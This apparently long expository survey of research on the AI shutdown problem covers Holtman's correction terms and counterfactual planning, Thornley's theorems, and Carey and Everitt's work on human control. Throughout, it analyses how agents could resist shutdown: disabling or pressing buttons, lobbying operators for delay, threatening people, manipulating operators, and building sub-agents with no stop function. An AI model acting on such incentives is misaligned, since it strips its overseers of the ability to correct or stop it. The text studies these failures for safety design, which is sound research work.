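An agent with no correction is more careful here. At a 0.6 chance of winning, the bet gains an average of 4 points. But losing it brings the press forward by three steps, in which the agent builds electric cars instead of petrol cars. The uncorrected agent loses about 24 points as a result, or nearly 10 on average, so it refuses the bet. The corrected agent is indifferent to an early press, so it accepts the bet and causes one four times out of ten.

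Holtman answers that the real world offers more choices. If the agent could take the same bet without an arm, and building an arm used resources, it would bet without building one.

### A tenth of a car

Holtman also tested the tie directly. In step 3, his agent could press the button itself or permanently disable it. Either action multiplied the number of cars the agent built in that step by a factor P_f.

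| P_f | What the agent does in step 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | Leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | Is indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 1.01 or 1.02 | Presses the button or disables it, with no preference between the two |

When P_f is 1.01, the agent builds 10.1 cars instead of 10 and gains 0.2 points, but in doing so it takes away people's ability to stop petrol production for the rest of the run. The correction removes the agent's reason to destroy the button but gives it no reason to preserve it.

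A factor above 1 is easy to imagine outside the simulator. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, points out that his agent is indifferent only to the signal that reaches its computer. The agent may still want the device that sends the signal for spare parts. Someone could also deliberately give the agent a reason to disable the button, for example by offering it cars in return.

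### Making interference expensive

Holtman proposes keeping P_f below 1 by designing the agent and the button so that interference uses a lot of resources. He thinks this is usually not very difficult. A capable agent will understand that it could earn points by building cars with the resources it would need to attack a button. He considers a silently disabled button more dangerous than an unwanted press, so designers should above all make sure that disabling the button takes a lot of resources.

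In his example, a remote operations centre keeps sending the agent new messages that permit it to continue with its normal goal. The centre signs them with a private key that the agent doesn't know. A process inside the agent's computer checks the signatures and treats a missing message as a button press, so people can stop the agent by telling the centre to stop sending messages. To disable this button from outside, the agent would have to build a fake centre that sends valid messages, and it could get the key it needs only by breaking the encryption or attacking the real centre.

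This design puts part of the button where the agent has some reason to protect it. Holtman had shown that, other things being equal, his agent prefers to keep its reward function intact, and the checking process is part of that function. The agent has no reason to protect the operations centre or the secrecy of the key, so those depend on encryption, locks and guards. The design also makes the button much easier to press than to disable, because cutting the connection counts as a press. An agent that could save a little electricity by unplugging its receiver would have a reason to do so, contrary to desideratum 3.

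Holtman suggests adding a safety zone around the computer and the receiver, with a penalty as soon as any object enters it. He accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

Holtman claims only that these measures make the agent very likely to meet desiderata 2 and 3, provided that the normal goal contains no incentive of its own to manipulate the button. Soares and colleagues wrote the desiderata as requirements on the utility function, which must not give the agent an incentive to prevent or cause a press. They also warned against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". With Holtman's measures, the same reward function can meet the desiderata in one factory and fail to meet them in another, depending on how the engineers have installed the button. The remedy is therefore a physical safeguard added to the reward function, and Holtman's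 theorems don't cover that safeguard.

The correction makes that safeguard much easier to build. In a 25-step run, an uncorrected agent gains about 46 points by disabling the button at the start, so the safeguard has to make it lose more than that for interfering. The corrected agent gains nothing from the absence of a press, so the loss only has to exceed any other gain from interfering, such as spare parts. But designers have to anticipate every such gain.

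In 2023 a forum commenter who had skimmed the 2019 paper argued that Holtman's agent would have an incentive to press the button after all. The commenter read g_c, the optional penalty in the normal goal, as an extra reward for shutting down, and thought Holtman had forgotten to include it in the correction. On that reading, an agent with enough lobbying power would get the button pressed sooner to collect that reward.

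Holtman replied that g_c serves to make the agent maintain the equipment it will need after a press. He added that an incentive to press the button would have shown up in his simulations and made his proof impossible. He was right that the agent has no such incentive, because the penalty is part of R′_N, and the first half of the correction calculates what the agent would have earned if it had continued under R′_N. An agent with neglected equipment loses 10,000 points per step if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the correction subtracts the same penalties, so the agent can't escape them by getting itself shut down. The agent is still indifferent to whether the button itself survives, and Holtman referred the commenter to the physical arrangements around the button for keeping it in working order.

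### Lobbying for other reasons

An expensive button doesn't help if the agent can influence the people who use it and loses something when they do. Holtman's 2020 paper describes a version of the factory in which people change the agent's goal through an input terminal instead of a button. If the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after they tell it to stop, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory. They wreck the equipment for petrol cars but leave the electric line intact.

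The corrected agent switches to electric cars immediately, so nobody attacks its factory. But to calculate its compensation, it has to imagine an agent that keeps building petrol cars after the update, and people attack that agent's factory. Suppose there are 19 steps left and nobody can delay the attack. Without the update, petrol cars would have been worth about 173 points. In the imagined future, the agent builds petrol cars for three steps and electric cars for sixteen, which is worth about 114. The update therefore leaves the real agent 59 points worse off, which gives it a reason to delay the update. The correction fails in the same way when operators have to halt an assembly line to reach the button.

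In the simulation, the agent lobbied for a later update at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.3 or less it didn't lobby, because it would have had to give up too many cars for each step of delay. It didn't lobby at 1.0 or more either, because an agent this persuasive could hold off the attack in the imagined future while giving up few cars, so it would lose almost nothing from the update. Holtman found it encouraging that the incentive disappears in the most powerful agents. That pattern depends on people being as easy to talk out of an attack as out of an update. If they would attack no matter what the agent said, a very persuasive agent would still have a reason to delay the update.

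In the second version of his 2019 paper, Holtman says this agent provably satisfies all six of his desiderata and still does some "lobbying for other reasons". The lobbying follows from desideratum 5, because the corrected agent copies what an agent with only the normal goal would do, and that agent would also want to delay an update that leads people to attack its factory. However, desideratum 2 seems to forbid lobbying people to press the button later. The agent satisfies all six only if desiderata 2 and 3 rule out just the incentives that come from the change of goal itself, not those that come from people's reactions to it. This is a weaker standard than most readers of the 2015 list would expect.

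Holtman isn't sure a designer can ever remove the remaining incentive completely. He accepts it because the alternative is to detect and punish manipulation, and nobody can build a sensor that can detect it reliably. A camera might recognise a robot holding back a person on the way to the terminal, but restraining people is only one form of manipulation. His correction needs only signals that engineers can easily provide.

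### A narrow problem solved?

The idea behind the repair is simple enough that people rediscover it. Raemon (2025) posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important [IABED Resources]*, online material that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In it, a computer scientist suggests one clever way after another to balance two goals. The reply is that such ideas amount to making the AI believe that nobody can press the button. The AI would then terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks coincide with presses.

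A commenter objected that Armstrong's indifference, with a known adjustment against managing the news, "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals at any time. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will get £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk.

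Bob has no reason to scare Alice after a setback. If he gets lost and ends up 40 minutes from the bridge, a button press will give him only what he could expect from there. The commenter is right that this removes the problem described in the book's material. But Bob is as indifferent to the button as Holtman's agent, so he would trade the radio that receives Alice's signal for a free taxi ride to the bridge.

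Another participant in the discussion concluded that no clever trick makes expected utility maximisers corrigible, based on the published papers and the lack of success so far. The commenter claimed only to have solved the switching problem, and corrigibility requires more than that, so the two conclusions are compatible.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked more generally which agents will try to control a shutdown button and proved three theorems about them. One theorem considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent prefers to stay on, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers to be off, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent meets these conditions:

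- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has (Option Set Independence).
- It predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly (Backward Induction).
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between prospects that it considers equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
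- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers.

This matters because another theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about the button, if their preferences are transitive, independent of the other options and complete. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

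The remaining theorem concerns the utility an agent loses by interfering with the button, which Holtman's remedy relies on as a deterrent. The theorem keeps the same three conditions and adds two more. The agent must be indifferent between histories that have the same utility at every step and in which the button is pressed at the same time, and it must be patient enough to give up some utility now for more later. Such an agent will sometimes sacrifice utility to prevent or cause a press, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley concludes that designers can't rely on this loss of utility to keep a capable agent from interfering with its button.

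Suppose the car factory runs forever and people will press the button after step 6. An uncorrected agent that discounts future rewards by 10% per step will give up to 53 points at the start to disable the button. If it discounts them by only 1%, it will give up as much as 941 points.

A compensated agent escapes this result because it breaks one of the conditions. Thornley notes that an agent with Armstrong's correcting term would violate Option Set Independence, since the term varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent can either discover 50 facts now and be shut down in the next step, or spend this step blocking the button and discover 101 facts in the next. Without compensation, it blocks the button, because 101 is more than 50. With Holtman's kind of correction, it is credited at shutdown with the 101 facts it could otherwise have discovered,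 for a total of 151, so it leaves the button alone. The value of shutdown depends on the agent's other options, since it would have been only 10 if the agent could have discovered only 10 facts in the next step.

Thornley thinks that this approach "shows some promise" but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found in 2015. One of these was managing the news, which the later corrections remove. Thornley's argument about what agents will sacrifice is also much weaker against an agent with an exact correction, because even a very patient agent won't give up anything for something that is worth nothing to it. The argument applies again wherever the correction is inexact. In Holtman's factory with the angry public, for example, the agent loses 59 points if it is updated, and it is willing to give up cars to delay the update.

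Thornley is also sceptical of training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. A capable agent could use misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or get others to interfere on its behalf, all without putting an object in Holtman's safety zone. Designers could penalise each method they think of, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or just a list of forbidden methods. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

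The theorems also explain why the agent in the P_f test changed its behaviour for a tenth of a car. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them makes it prefer that one. But if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good, a small improvement to one may still leave it without a preference. An agent with such a gap between a working button and a disabled one might not disable the button for a tenth of a car. Thornley was therefore exploring whether designers could train agents to have incomplete preferences. A participant in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important [IABED Resources]* pointed out that such an agent also needs a rule for choosing between options when it has no preference, and that only some rules are compatible with shutdown.

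## Do they keep shutdown working in the machines they build?

Desideratum 4 requires an agent to build sub-agents and successor agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The 2015 agent didn't meet this requirement, and Soares and colleagues expected the failure to be "trickier to fix" than managing the news. A successor agent is the agent itself after some later change. Holtman's design improves on the 2015 agent in this case because his agent has a reason to keep its own shutdown goal intact. But a crane or an assembly line runs on its own software, without the agent's reward function, so the agent can protect that function and still build a crane with no off switch.

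### The second assembly line

Holtman tested this by letting the factory agent expand. The agent can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars. It can build either of two kinds of sub-agent, which take the same resources. One kind stops its line when the main agent sends it a signal, while the other can't process signals and keeps building petrol cars. Holtman's model treats a sub-agent as one more physical process in the world, so the main agent can control a sub-agent only to the extent that it built the sub-agent to respond.

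An agent with no correction term builds the production line that can be stopped. It lobbies to delay the button press, but it also plans for the time afterwards, when it will lose 2 points for every petrol car made. It sends the stop signal one time step before the press, because the signal takes one step to arrive. An agent with the correction term f_c is indifferent between that line and one that cannot be stopped.

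To see why, suppose people press the button with 19 steps to go, while the second line is building 10 petrol cars per step. Under the normal goal, the two lines together would have earned 40 points per step, or about 346 points in total after discounting. After the press, the main line switches to electric cars and earns 10 points per step. If the second line can't stop, it loses 20 points per step, so the factory loses a net 10 points per step. If the second line responds to the signal, it loses 20 points once and then stops.

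| With 19 steps to go | Line that can't stop | Line that stops on a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Points the agent will earn under the shutdown goal | −86.5 | 66.5 |
| Correction f_c | 346 + 86.5 = 432.5 | 346 − 66.5 = 279.5 |
| Total | 346 | 346 |

The unstoppable line does 153 points of damage after the shutdown button is pressed, but the correction is also 153 points larger, which cancels the loss. If a stop function used as many resources as one petrol car, the agent would leave it out. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper therefore still applies, and an agent will accept any loss under the shutdown goal for the smallest gain under the normal goal.

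Holtman's proof for desideratum 5 leads to the same conclusion. Before the button is pressed, his agent acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal, and in this factory such an agent gains nothing from a switch that stops petrol cars. With f_c alone, proving that the agent meets desideratum 5 therefore also proves that it won't spend resources on meeting desideratum 4.

When the two lines need the same resources, the agent's tie-breaking rule decides which one it builds. Holtman's rule prefers actions that leave the reward function alone, which doesn't help here. For the remaining ties, he suggests, as an example, choosing the shortest sequence of commands, and the instructions for a line without a stop function may well be shorter.

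### A penalty for losing the ability to shut down

The agent neglects its own equipment in the same way if it needs that equipment only after a press. In another set of runs, a process in the factory's surroundings will end the agent's ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless the agent builds one fewer petrol car at step 3. The uncorrected agent builds one fewer, but the agent with f_c does not. When people press the button after step 6, the agent with f_c builds electric cars for three steps and then produces nothing for the rest of the run.

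Holtman's sixth desideratum, on maintaining what shutdown will need, rules out this neglect. To meet it, he added the penalty g_c to the normal goal:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < 5, and 0 otherwise

Here V(R_S, R_S x) is the number of points that an agent with only the shutdown goal could expect from world x onwards. At each step before the press, the agent loses 10,000 points if shutting down from its current situation would score less than 5.

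A single working electric line earns 10 points even with only one step left, so it always passes this test. If the agent can no longer build electric cars, the expected score is 0, and the agent incurs the penalty at every further step of normal work. With g_c added, the agent gave up one petrol car at step 3 and kept its electric line.

Holtman's agent also built the stoppable second line. In the example with 19 steps to go, the unstoppable line leaves a shutdown score of −86.5, far below the threshold, while the stoppable one leaves 66.5. Unlike the uncorrected agent, Holtman's agent sends the stop signal only after the button press, so the second line builds ten more petrol cars first. The agent accepts that loss because, until the press, it works for a future in which petrol production continues.

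### What the penalty leaves out

The 2015 paper left open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. With g_c, the agent gives up nothing extra while it is safely above the threshold, but will give up almost anything to avoid falling below it. Even one penalty in the last of 25 steps counts as a loss of about 800 points when valued at the start, while petrol cars earn about 186 points in the whole run. A 1 in 1,000 chance of being below the threshold for one step loses the agent 10 points on average, or half a step's production.

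Holtman's exception to desideratum 5 for this penalty seems reasonable, because any stop function requires some sacrifice. But the designers now have to choose a threshold and a penalty, which requires knowing roughly what score a successful shutdown will get.

A more serious weakness is that the threshold applies to the total score. Suppose the agent can build a small second line that never stops and makes two petrol cars per step. After a press, this line loses 4 points per step, but the electric line earns 10, so the total never falls below 6 and the penalty never applies. The agent would leave out the stop function even if that saved only one car. With a more productive electric line that built 40 cars per step, the agent could also leave the full-sized petrol line running without a penalty.

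Soares and colleagues rejected penalties as a shortcut, including one for building agents without shutdown buttons, because an agent with something to gain would look for loopholes. Their objection is weaker against Holtman's design, because f_c already makes the agent indifferent to whether people press the button, so it places no extra value on an unstoppable machine. But the agent can still save the resources that a stop function would take, so it will look for the machines that take the fewest resources while keeping it above the threshold, and some of those won't stop.

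A commenter in the 2019 discussion under Holtman's announcement compared his approach to penalties for side effects. The difficulties the commenter saw with such penalties included making sure that they miss nothing and weighing them against performance. The commenter also worried that an agent that does its own machine learning might have no reason to make the resulting program as harmless as itself. The worry concerned an agent whose reward function lies outside the world, and Holtman pointed out that his main design is different. But it also applies to his agent with f_c alone, which takes no more care over a program it trains than over an assembly line.

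Holtman conceded that his approach "still has some hairy problems with agent modification and sub-agents". He found them easier to work on than the problems with the alternative a commenter preferred, an agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode. Its designers would have to make sure that every successor it built was equally short-sighted.

### Engines and a hobby club

The penalty applies only to harm that the shutdown goal measures. Holtman gives an example of a sub-agent that runs a line for petrol engines. The shutdown goal subtracts points for finished petrol cars but not for engines, so the engine line doesn't lower the shutdown score however long it runs. Adding g_c therefore gives the agent no extra reason to build a stop function into this line, although Desideratum 4 makes no exception for machines that produce only parts.

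For such cases Holtman relies on what he calls an emergent incentive, one that nobody has to program. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know exactly which tasks it will want done later, so it can expect to do better with sub-agents that it can stop and redirect, even if they take more resources to build. Holtman assumes that this is enough to satisfy desideratum 4. At first he says only that one can expect the incentive in most situations. In his final review of the desiderata, he treats it as shown for "all likely AGI agents", although he has given neither a proof nor a simulation of it.

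The expectation is plausible, since an agent may want to redirect its engine line when demand changes or steel runs out. But the most important change of plan is the button press, which is the one desideratum 4 is about, and f_c makes the agent invest as if the button will never be pressed. If the agent is confident that it will always need engines for its normal goal, it has no reason to build a stop function. Even if the line can stop, the agent may not stop it. Engines are worth nothing under the shutdown goal, so after the press the agent has a reason to stop the line only if it can use the freed resources for something else, such as electric cars.

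Holtman suggests several ways to strengthen the incentive. If agents buy their components on the open market, society could ensure that sub-agents with a stop function are always cheaper to build than those without one. Like his advice to make interference with the button expensive, this settles from outside a choice about which the agent is indifferent. It works only as long as the agent can't make cheaper components itself. Alternatively, designers could add a penalty to the shutdown goal or to g_c for any sub-agent that the agent originally created and that nobody can stop, but they would have to define "originally created" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

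These definitions are especially difficult when the agent's projects involve other people. Holtman imagines that the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which then go into the agent's cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably stop paying the subsidies. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members if they start another one with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point. "Stop" could then mean reducing motion and some kinds of energy conversion as far as possible in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This would spare the new club, but also exempt any unstoppable machine that the agent had sold or given away.

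### A weaker correction

Holtman also tried an agent without the penalty that receives only 90% of the correction. If V_N and V_S are the two halves of f_c, a press is then worth

V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S) = 0.9 V_N + 0.1 V_S

What happens under the shutdown goal now counts at a tenth of its value. In the example with 19 steps to go, a press is worth about 318 points if the agent has built the stoppable line and 303 if it has built the other. This difference gives the agent a reason to build the stoppable line, and it did so in the simulation.

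But the agent would expect 346 points from continued petrol production, so it now loses if the button is pressed. In Holtman's run it lobbied for delay in two steps, and people pressed the button after step 8 instead of step 6. Holtman calls this incentive weak, but it violates desideratum 2, and the full correction removes any reason to lobby in the same situation.

The small number ε in Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has a similar effect, but it reduces only the second half of the correction. With ε = 0.1, a press would be worth about 353 points with the stoppable line and 337 with the unstoppable one. The agent would again prefer the stoppable line by about 15 points. It would then gain about 7 points from a press, so it would have a slight reason to bring the press forward.

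### The same failure in other models

Ryan Carey found related problems in assistance games, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn from the person what that reward is. In the examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a programming error gives the agent a reward function with a wrong sign in one case out of ten. In half of those cases, or 5% of the time, the agent does something that loses the person 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, while the best possible result is only 2 points, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give.

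Code that forces the agent to shut down on request solves this as long as the agent can't avoid the request. The person asks for a safe option worth 1 point and orders a shutdown if the agent does something else. A working agent earns the point and a faulty one shuts down, so the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

If the agent can bypass the button, compensation deters it only when the detour leaves it worse off. Carey points out that this case can also be read as one about sub-agents, where instead of taking a detour, the agent removes the parts of itself that would carry out a shutdown. If removing them brings a small gain, the compensated agent removes them, and the resulting machine can't shut down. Holtman's g_c would deter this if losing those parts pushed the shutdown score below the threshold.

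Carey also doesn't think exact indifference is a satisfactory solution, because it often leaves the agent's choice undefined. The agent could let the person break ties. But whenever it was able to shut down, it would be indifferent between doing so and its best alternative, so it would have to defer to the person every time, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

*Human Control*, by Carey and Everitt, makes the sub-agent problem explicit by modelling the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself. A shutdown counts as complete only when the agent and all its sub-agents have shut down, so an agent may decide to obey and still fail because it has already built a sub-agent that won't stop. An indifferent agent may build such sub-agents or neglect equipment that it uses only during shutdown, and it need not make sure that people give it the right instructions.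 Carey and Everitt's proof that indifference can lead to obedience avoids the sub-agent problem by assuming that the agent can still obey after its first action.

Carey and Everitt's formal analysis uses the 2015 correction, without a penalty like g_c, but they propose a condition called caution that resembles Holtman's penalty. An agent could obey every order and still make itself so indispensable that nobody dared to order it to shut down. A cautious agent makes sure that its shutdown would leave people no worse off than a neutral level, on average. Holtman's threshold also concerns how well a shutdown would go, but it is based on the shutdown goal, in which engines don't count, while caution is based on what people really value. This closes the gap in principle, but as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, designers who could write down what people really value would have much less need for a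 shutdown button.

*Human Control* also analyses causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and which comes closer to meeting desideratum 4. The agent chooses the policy with the highest sum of two expected scores:

E[R_N | do(no press)] + E[R_S | do(press)]

The word "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the button from outside, whatever the agent has done. The agent therefore has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed, but it has a reason to prepare for a press. In Holtman's factory, a stop function that used up one petrol car would lower the first score by 2 points and raise the second by about 150, so the agent would include it. Carey and Everitt prove that this agent obeys shutdown instructions if an obedient policy exists and indifference is enough to keep people vigilant and shutdown harmless. They no longer need to assume that every attractive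 first action leaves the agent able to obey.

Causal indifference also requires departing from desideratum 5. The agent gives the shutdown goal the same weight however unlikely a button press is. It would give up 100 points of normal work to gain 101 points in a shutdown that will almost certainly never happen. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes a different approach and needs an extension to cover newly built agents.

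An agent with causal indifference may also mislead its operators. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator has an even chance of wanting a shutdown. Unless the agent manipulates them, they ask for one exactly when they want it. The normal reward favours manipulation. Under either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates the operator and then does whatever the operator asks. On average, the operator is worse off than if the agent had shut down, because they sometimes want a shutdown but don't request it.

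## What did Holtman's input terminal and counterfactual planning add?

Holtman's 2019 agent could change its goal only once, to a shutdown goal that its designers had written before starting it. But people often discover what is wrong with a goal by watching an agent pursue it. In 2020, Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. They can use the terminal to close a loophole, give the agent different work or make it switch itself off. A short version of the 2020 paper appeared at AGI-20, a conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2021, he dropped the correction term and got the same behaviour by changing the model in which the agent plans.

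### A goal that people can replace

The agent now has two reward functions. People upload the payload reward function and can replace it at any time. The container reward function never changes and scores each step using the current payload.

This arrangement is dangerous without a correction, because the agent's best plan would be to upload a payload that gives an enormous reward for every step, or to manipulate people into uploading one.

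To remove this incentive, Holtman generalised his 2019 correction. Let i be the current payload, p the payload one step earlier, and x the rest of the world. If i and p are the same, the agent simply gets the reward that i specifies. If they differ, it also gets

V(p, x) − V(i, x)

Here V(p, x) is the total the agent could expect from now on if it pursued p forever, and V(i, x) is the same for i. The designers don't need to know i in advance, because the agent calculates both values when the new function arrives.

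Suppose the car factory runs forever and the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Petrol cars earn 20 points per step, for a discounted total of 200. People then upload a reward function under which the agent can earn at most 10 points per step, by making electric cars, for a discounted total of 100. The correction adds 200 − 100 = 100 points, so the agent's expected total stays at 200.

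Later, they upload a third function, under which the factory could earn 40 points per step, or 400 in total. The correction is 100 − 400 = −300, so the agent still expects 100 points, as it did before the update. If the agent itself uploads a function that pays a trillion points per step, the same subtraction takes away everything it would gain.

The agent also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If they change their minds about global warming and upload the petrol function again, it goes back to building petrol cars.

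### What the 2020 proofs cover

Holtman proved that the agent always acts as it would if it were going to keep its current payload forever. This extends his 2019 results on desiderata 1 and 5 to any number of updates. The proof assumes that the terminal correctly reports the previous payload. It also needs a limit on the size of rewards, since an infinite reward would make the correction subtract infinity.

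He also proved that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signal from the terminal, meaning that it takes the same action in two worlds that differ only in how that signal comes about. For example, a committee might choose each new payload in one world, while the agent's own robots might choose it in the other.

This second proof also requires that if someone forced a different signal into the agent's computer, the rest of the world could change only through the agent's actions. This condition resembles the 2019 constraint that the agent's surroundings must not react to what is in its memory. The new theorems have no counterpart to the 2019 constraint C1, which required that the agent's best action leave its reward function intact. In those theorems, the container function is outside the modelled world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman calls this an obvious gap between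 the model and reality, and relies on engineering to protect the real computer.

The paper also describes a version of the agent that must learn how its world works. Its learned model contains the isolation condition by construction, so from the moment someone switches the agent on, it is indifferent to the terminal's signal, even if the real terminal doesn't meet the condition. Holtman contrasts this with a rule against breaking vases. A learning agent can't follow that rule reliably at first, because it doesn't yet know what breaks a vase, whereas indifference to the signal depends only on how the agent calculates.

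The agent is indifferent to the signal but still does some "lobbying for other reasons". Holtman explained in his announcement of the paper that this is because people's use of the terminal may coincide with other events the agent cares about. He thought a better correction should be possible, probably using special features added to the agent's surroundings, but he hadn't found one. A commenter suspected that the learning version would have the same problem, and Holtman replied that it affects even an agent with nothing left to learn.

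### Planning for a goal that may change

An agent that plans as if its payload will never change displays what Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. He compares it to a government agency that hands out grants for solar panels. The civil servants may know that the grants don't work and that the policy will end next month, but they keep approving applications under the existing rules until then. Companies do something similar when they tell a project team to ignore the risk that management will cancel the project. The team then has no reason to spend its budget lobbying management.

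This blindness also makes the agent specialise too much. In 2019, Holtman could prevent this with a penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars, because he knew that the shutdown goal would require them. With an input terminal, the next goal could be almost anything. He therefore proposed listing sample reward functions and penalising the agent whenever it could no longer score well enough on one of them. If the list included making paperclips, for example, the agent would have to keep its car factory flexible enough to convert.

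These penalties are part of the payload, so people can adjust them through the terminal. But the penalties protect only the abilities that someone thought to list. If nobody imagined that the factory might have to make ventilators, the agent could scrap the only machine that could make them.

### From one diagram to two

From the second half of 2019, Holtman tried to express indifference in causal influence diagrams. In these, circles stand for states of the world, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards, and arrows show what influences what. His 2020 diagram of the corrected agent also fitted the uncorrected one perfectly, so it did not show what made the design safer.

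After abandoning several notations, Holtman stopped using correction terms and gave each agent two diagrams. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces the idea with a game of dice. One circle stands for a green die and another for a red die. Arrows run from both to a third circle for the score, which is labeled as the sum of the two numbers. To construct a counterfactual game, we copy the diagram and change one label, so that the red die has a six on every side. If the green die lands the same way in both games, the altered game has the higher score unless the ordinary red die also shows a six, so the probability of a higher score is 5/6.

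A counterfactual planning agent does the same with a model of its surroundings:

1. It records what state the world was in, what action it took and what happened next.
2. From these records, it learns a function that predicts how the world will respond to each action.
3. It uses this function to construct a planning world, which starts from the present state but differs from reality in a way the designers have specified.
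4. It works out which action would earn the most reward in the planning world.
5. It takes that action in the real world, then repeats the process.

In a simple case, the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps. The real agent keeps running, but it never starts a project that would produce reward only after that many steps.

The diagrams also give designers a quick test for indifference. If no path of arrows leads from a decision through a particular circle to a reward, the agent is indifferent to whatever that circle represents, because changing it would leave the total reward the same. To make an agent indifferent to something, designers find every path from a decision to a reward that passes through its circle, and delete or reroute an arrow on each one. They have to choose these changes sensibly, since deleting every reward would make the agent indifferent to everything and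 useless.

### A stop button missing from the plan

The real agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". Pressing the button switches it permanently to "stop", after which it does nothing. A more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead. In the planning world, people can also press the button, but the agent can keep acting afterwards, so it has no direct reason to prevent a press. Because the real button stops the real agent regardless of what the agent assumed when planning, this design avoids the flaw in Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual, which would make an agent treat a real press only as evidence about a hypothetical one.

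Holtman adds a timer that stops the agent after a set number of steps, in case people can no longer press the button. The planning world leaves out the timer's effect as well.

The agent may still have an indirect reason to control the button. Suppose it considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The people in its planning world don't know that their button has no effect, so they are more likely to give in if the agent blocks their access to it first. The real agent may then block access to the real button. If people could always reach the button before the agent blocked it, both in reality and in the agent's predictions, the agent would no longer have a reason to follow this plan. But Holtman accepts that an agent with a good chance of blocking the button first might be unsafe.

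The agent could also damage the stopping mechanism for some unrelated reason, because of a mistaken prediction, or during a random action taken to learn. Holtman says no technique can reduce these risks to zero, and he recommends several independent safeguards.

### The input terminal without a correction

Designers can also use a planning world to build the input terminal. They reroute the arrows so that every future reward is calculated using the current payload. The terminal can still receive new payloads in the planning world, but these don't affect the agent's score.

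Holtman illustrates this with an agent that gets one point for each paperclip. It can make 10 paperclips in the first step, or use that step to upload a function that gives 10^10000 points per step. To complete the calculation, suppose that the agent makes 10 paperclips in the second step either way and counts second-step rewards at 90% of their value.

| First action | Score if an upload counts in the planning world | Score if the present payload scores everything |
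|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Upload the huge reward | 0 + 0.9 × 10^10000 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

An agent that used the middle column would fight anyone who guarded the terminal, even with only a 1% chance of winning, because 1% of that reward is still far more than 19. With the rerouted arrows, the upload gains the agent nothing and uses up a step.

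The agent still accepts updates. If people upload a function that subtracts a point for each new paperclip, the agent builds its next planning world with that function and stops making paperclips.

Holtman states that this agent behaves exactly like the corrected agent of 2020. This makes sense because the 2020 agent acted as if its payload would never change, and in the planning world it never does. The 2021 design therefore has the same remaining incentive to lobby. The people in its planning world may still attack the factory because their terminal doesn't work.

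The agent may also want the physical terminal for spare parts or scrap metal. Holtman addresses this by putting the terminal far from the factory and providing a steady supply of both closer by. This works only if the agent's learned model reflects those arrangements.

### A limit on the agent's power

Another interlock is meant to stop the agent before an intelligence explosion, in which it would improve too quickly for people to react. The agent calculates how much reward it expects to earn in its planning world and stops if the total exceeds a limit set by its designers. Holtman treats this total as a measure of power, following Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. The limit applies whether the power comes from intelligence, money or machinery.

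Suppose an agent running a paperclip factory normally expects a total of 100 points, and its designers set the limit at 1,000. If the agent discovers a way to take over other factories and expects 5,000, the interlock stops it before it carries out the plan. The planning world again leaves out the interlock's effect, so the agent has no direct reason to disable the interlock or to keep its expected total below the limit.

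The interlock detects only power that earns reward. An agent could become much more capable without reaching the limit if its new abilities don't help it make paperclips. The limit also depends on the units of the payload, so people may have to change it whenever they upload a new one. An agent that underestimates how much reward it can earn may not stop in time.

### An oracle that nobody reads

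The remaining device answers questions about the future. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. Suppose a bank's managers ask how many customers will withdraw their savings this week. If the oracle answers "nearly all of them" and customers hear about it, they may panic and withdraw their savings, making the prediction accurate.

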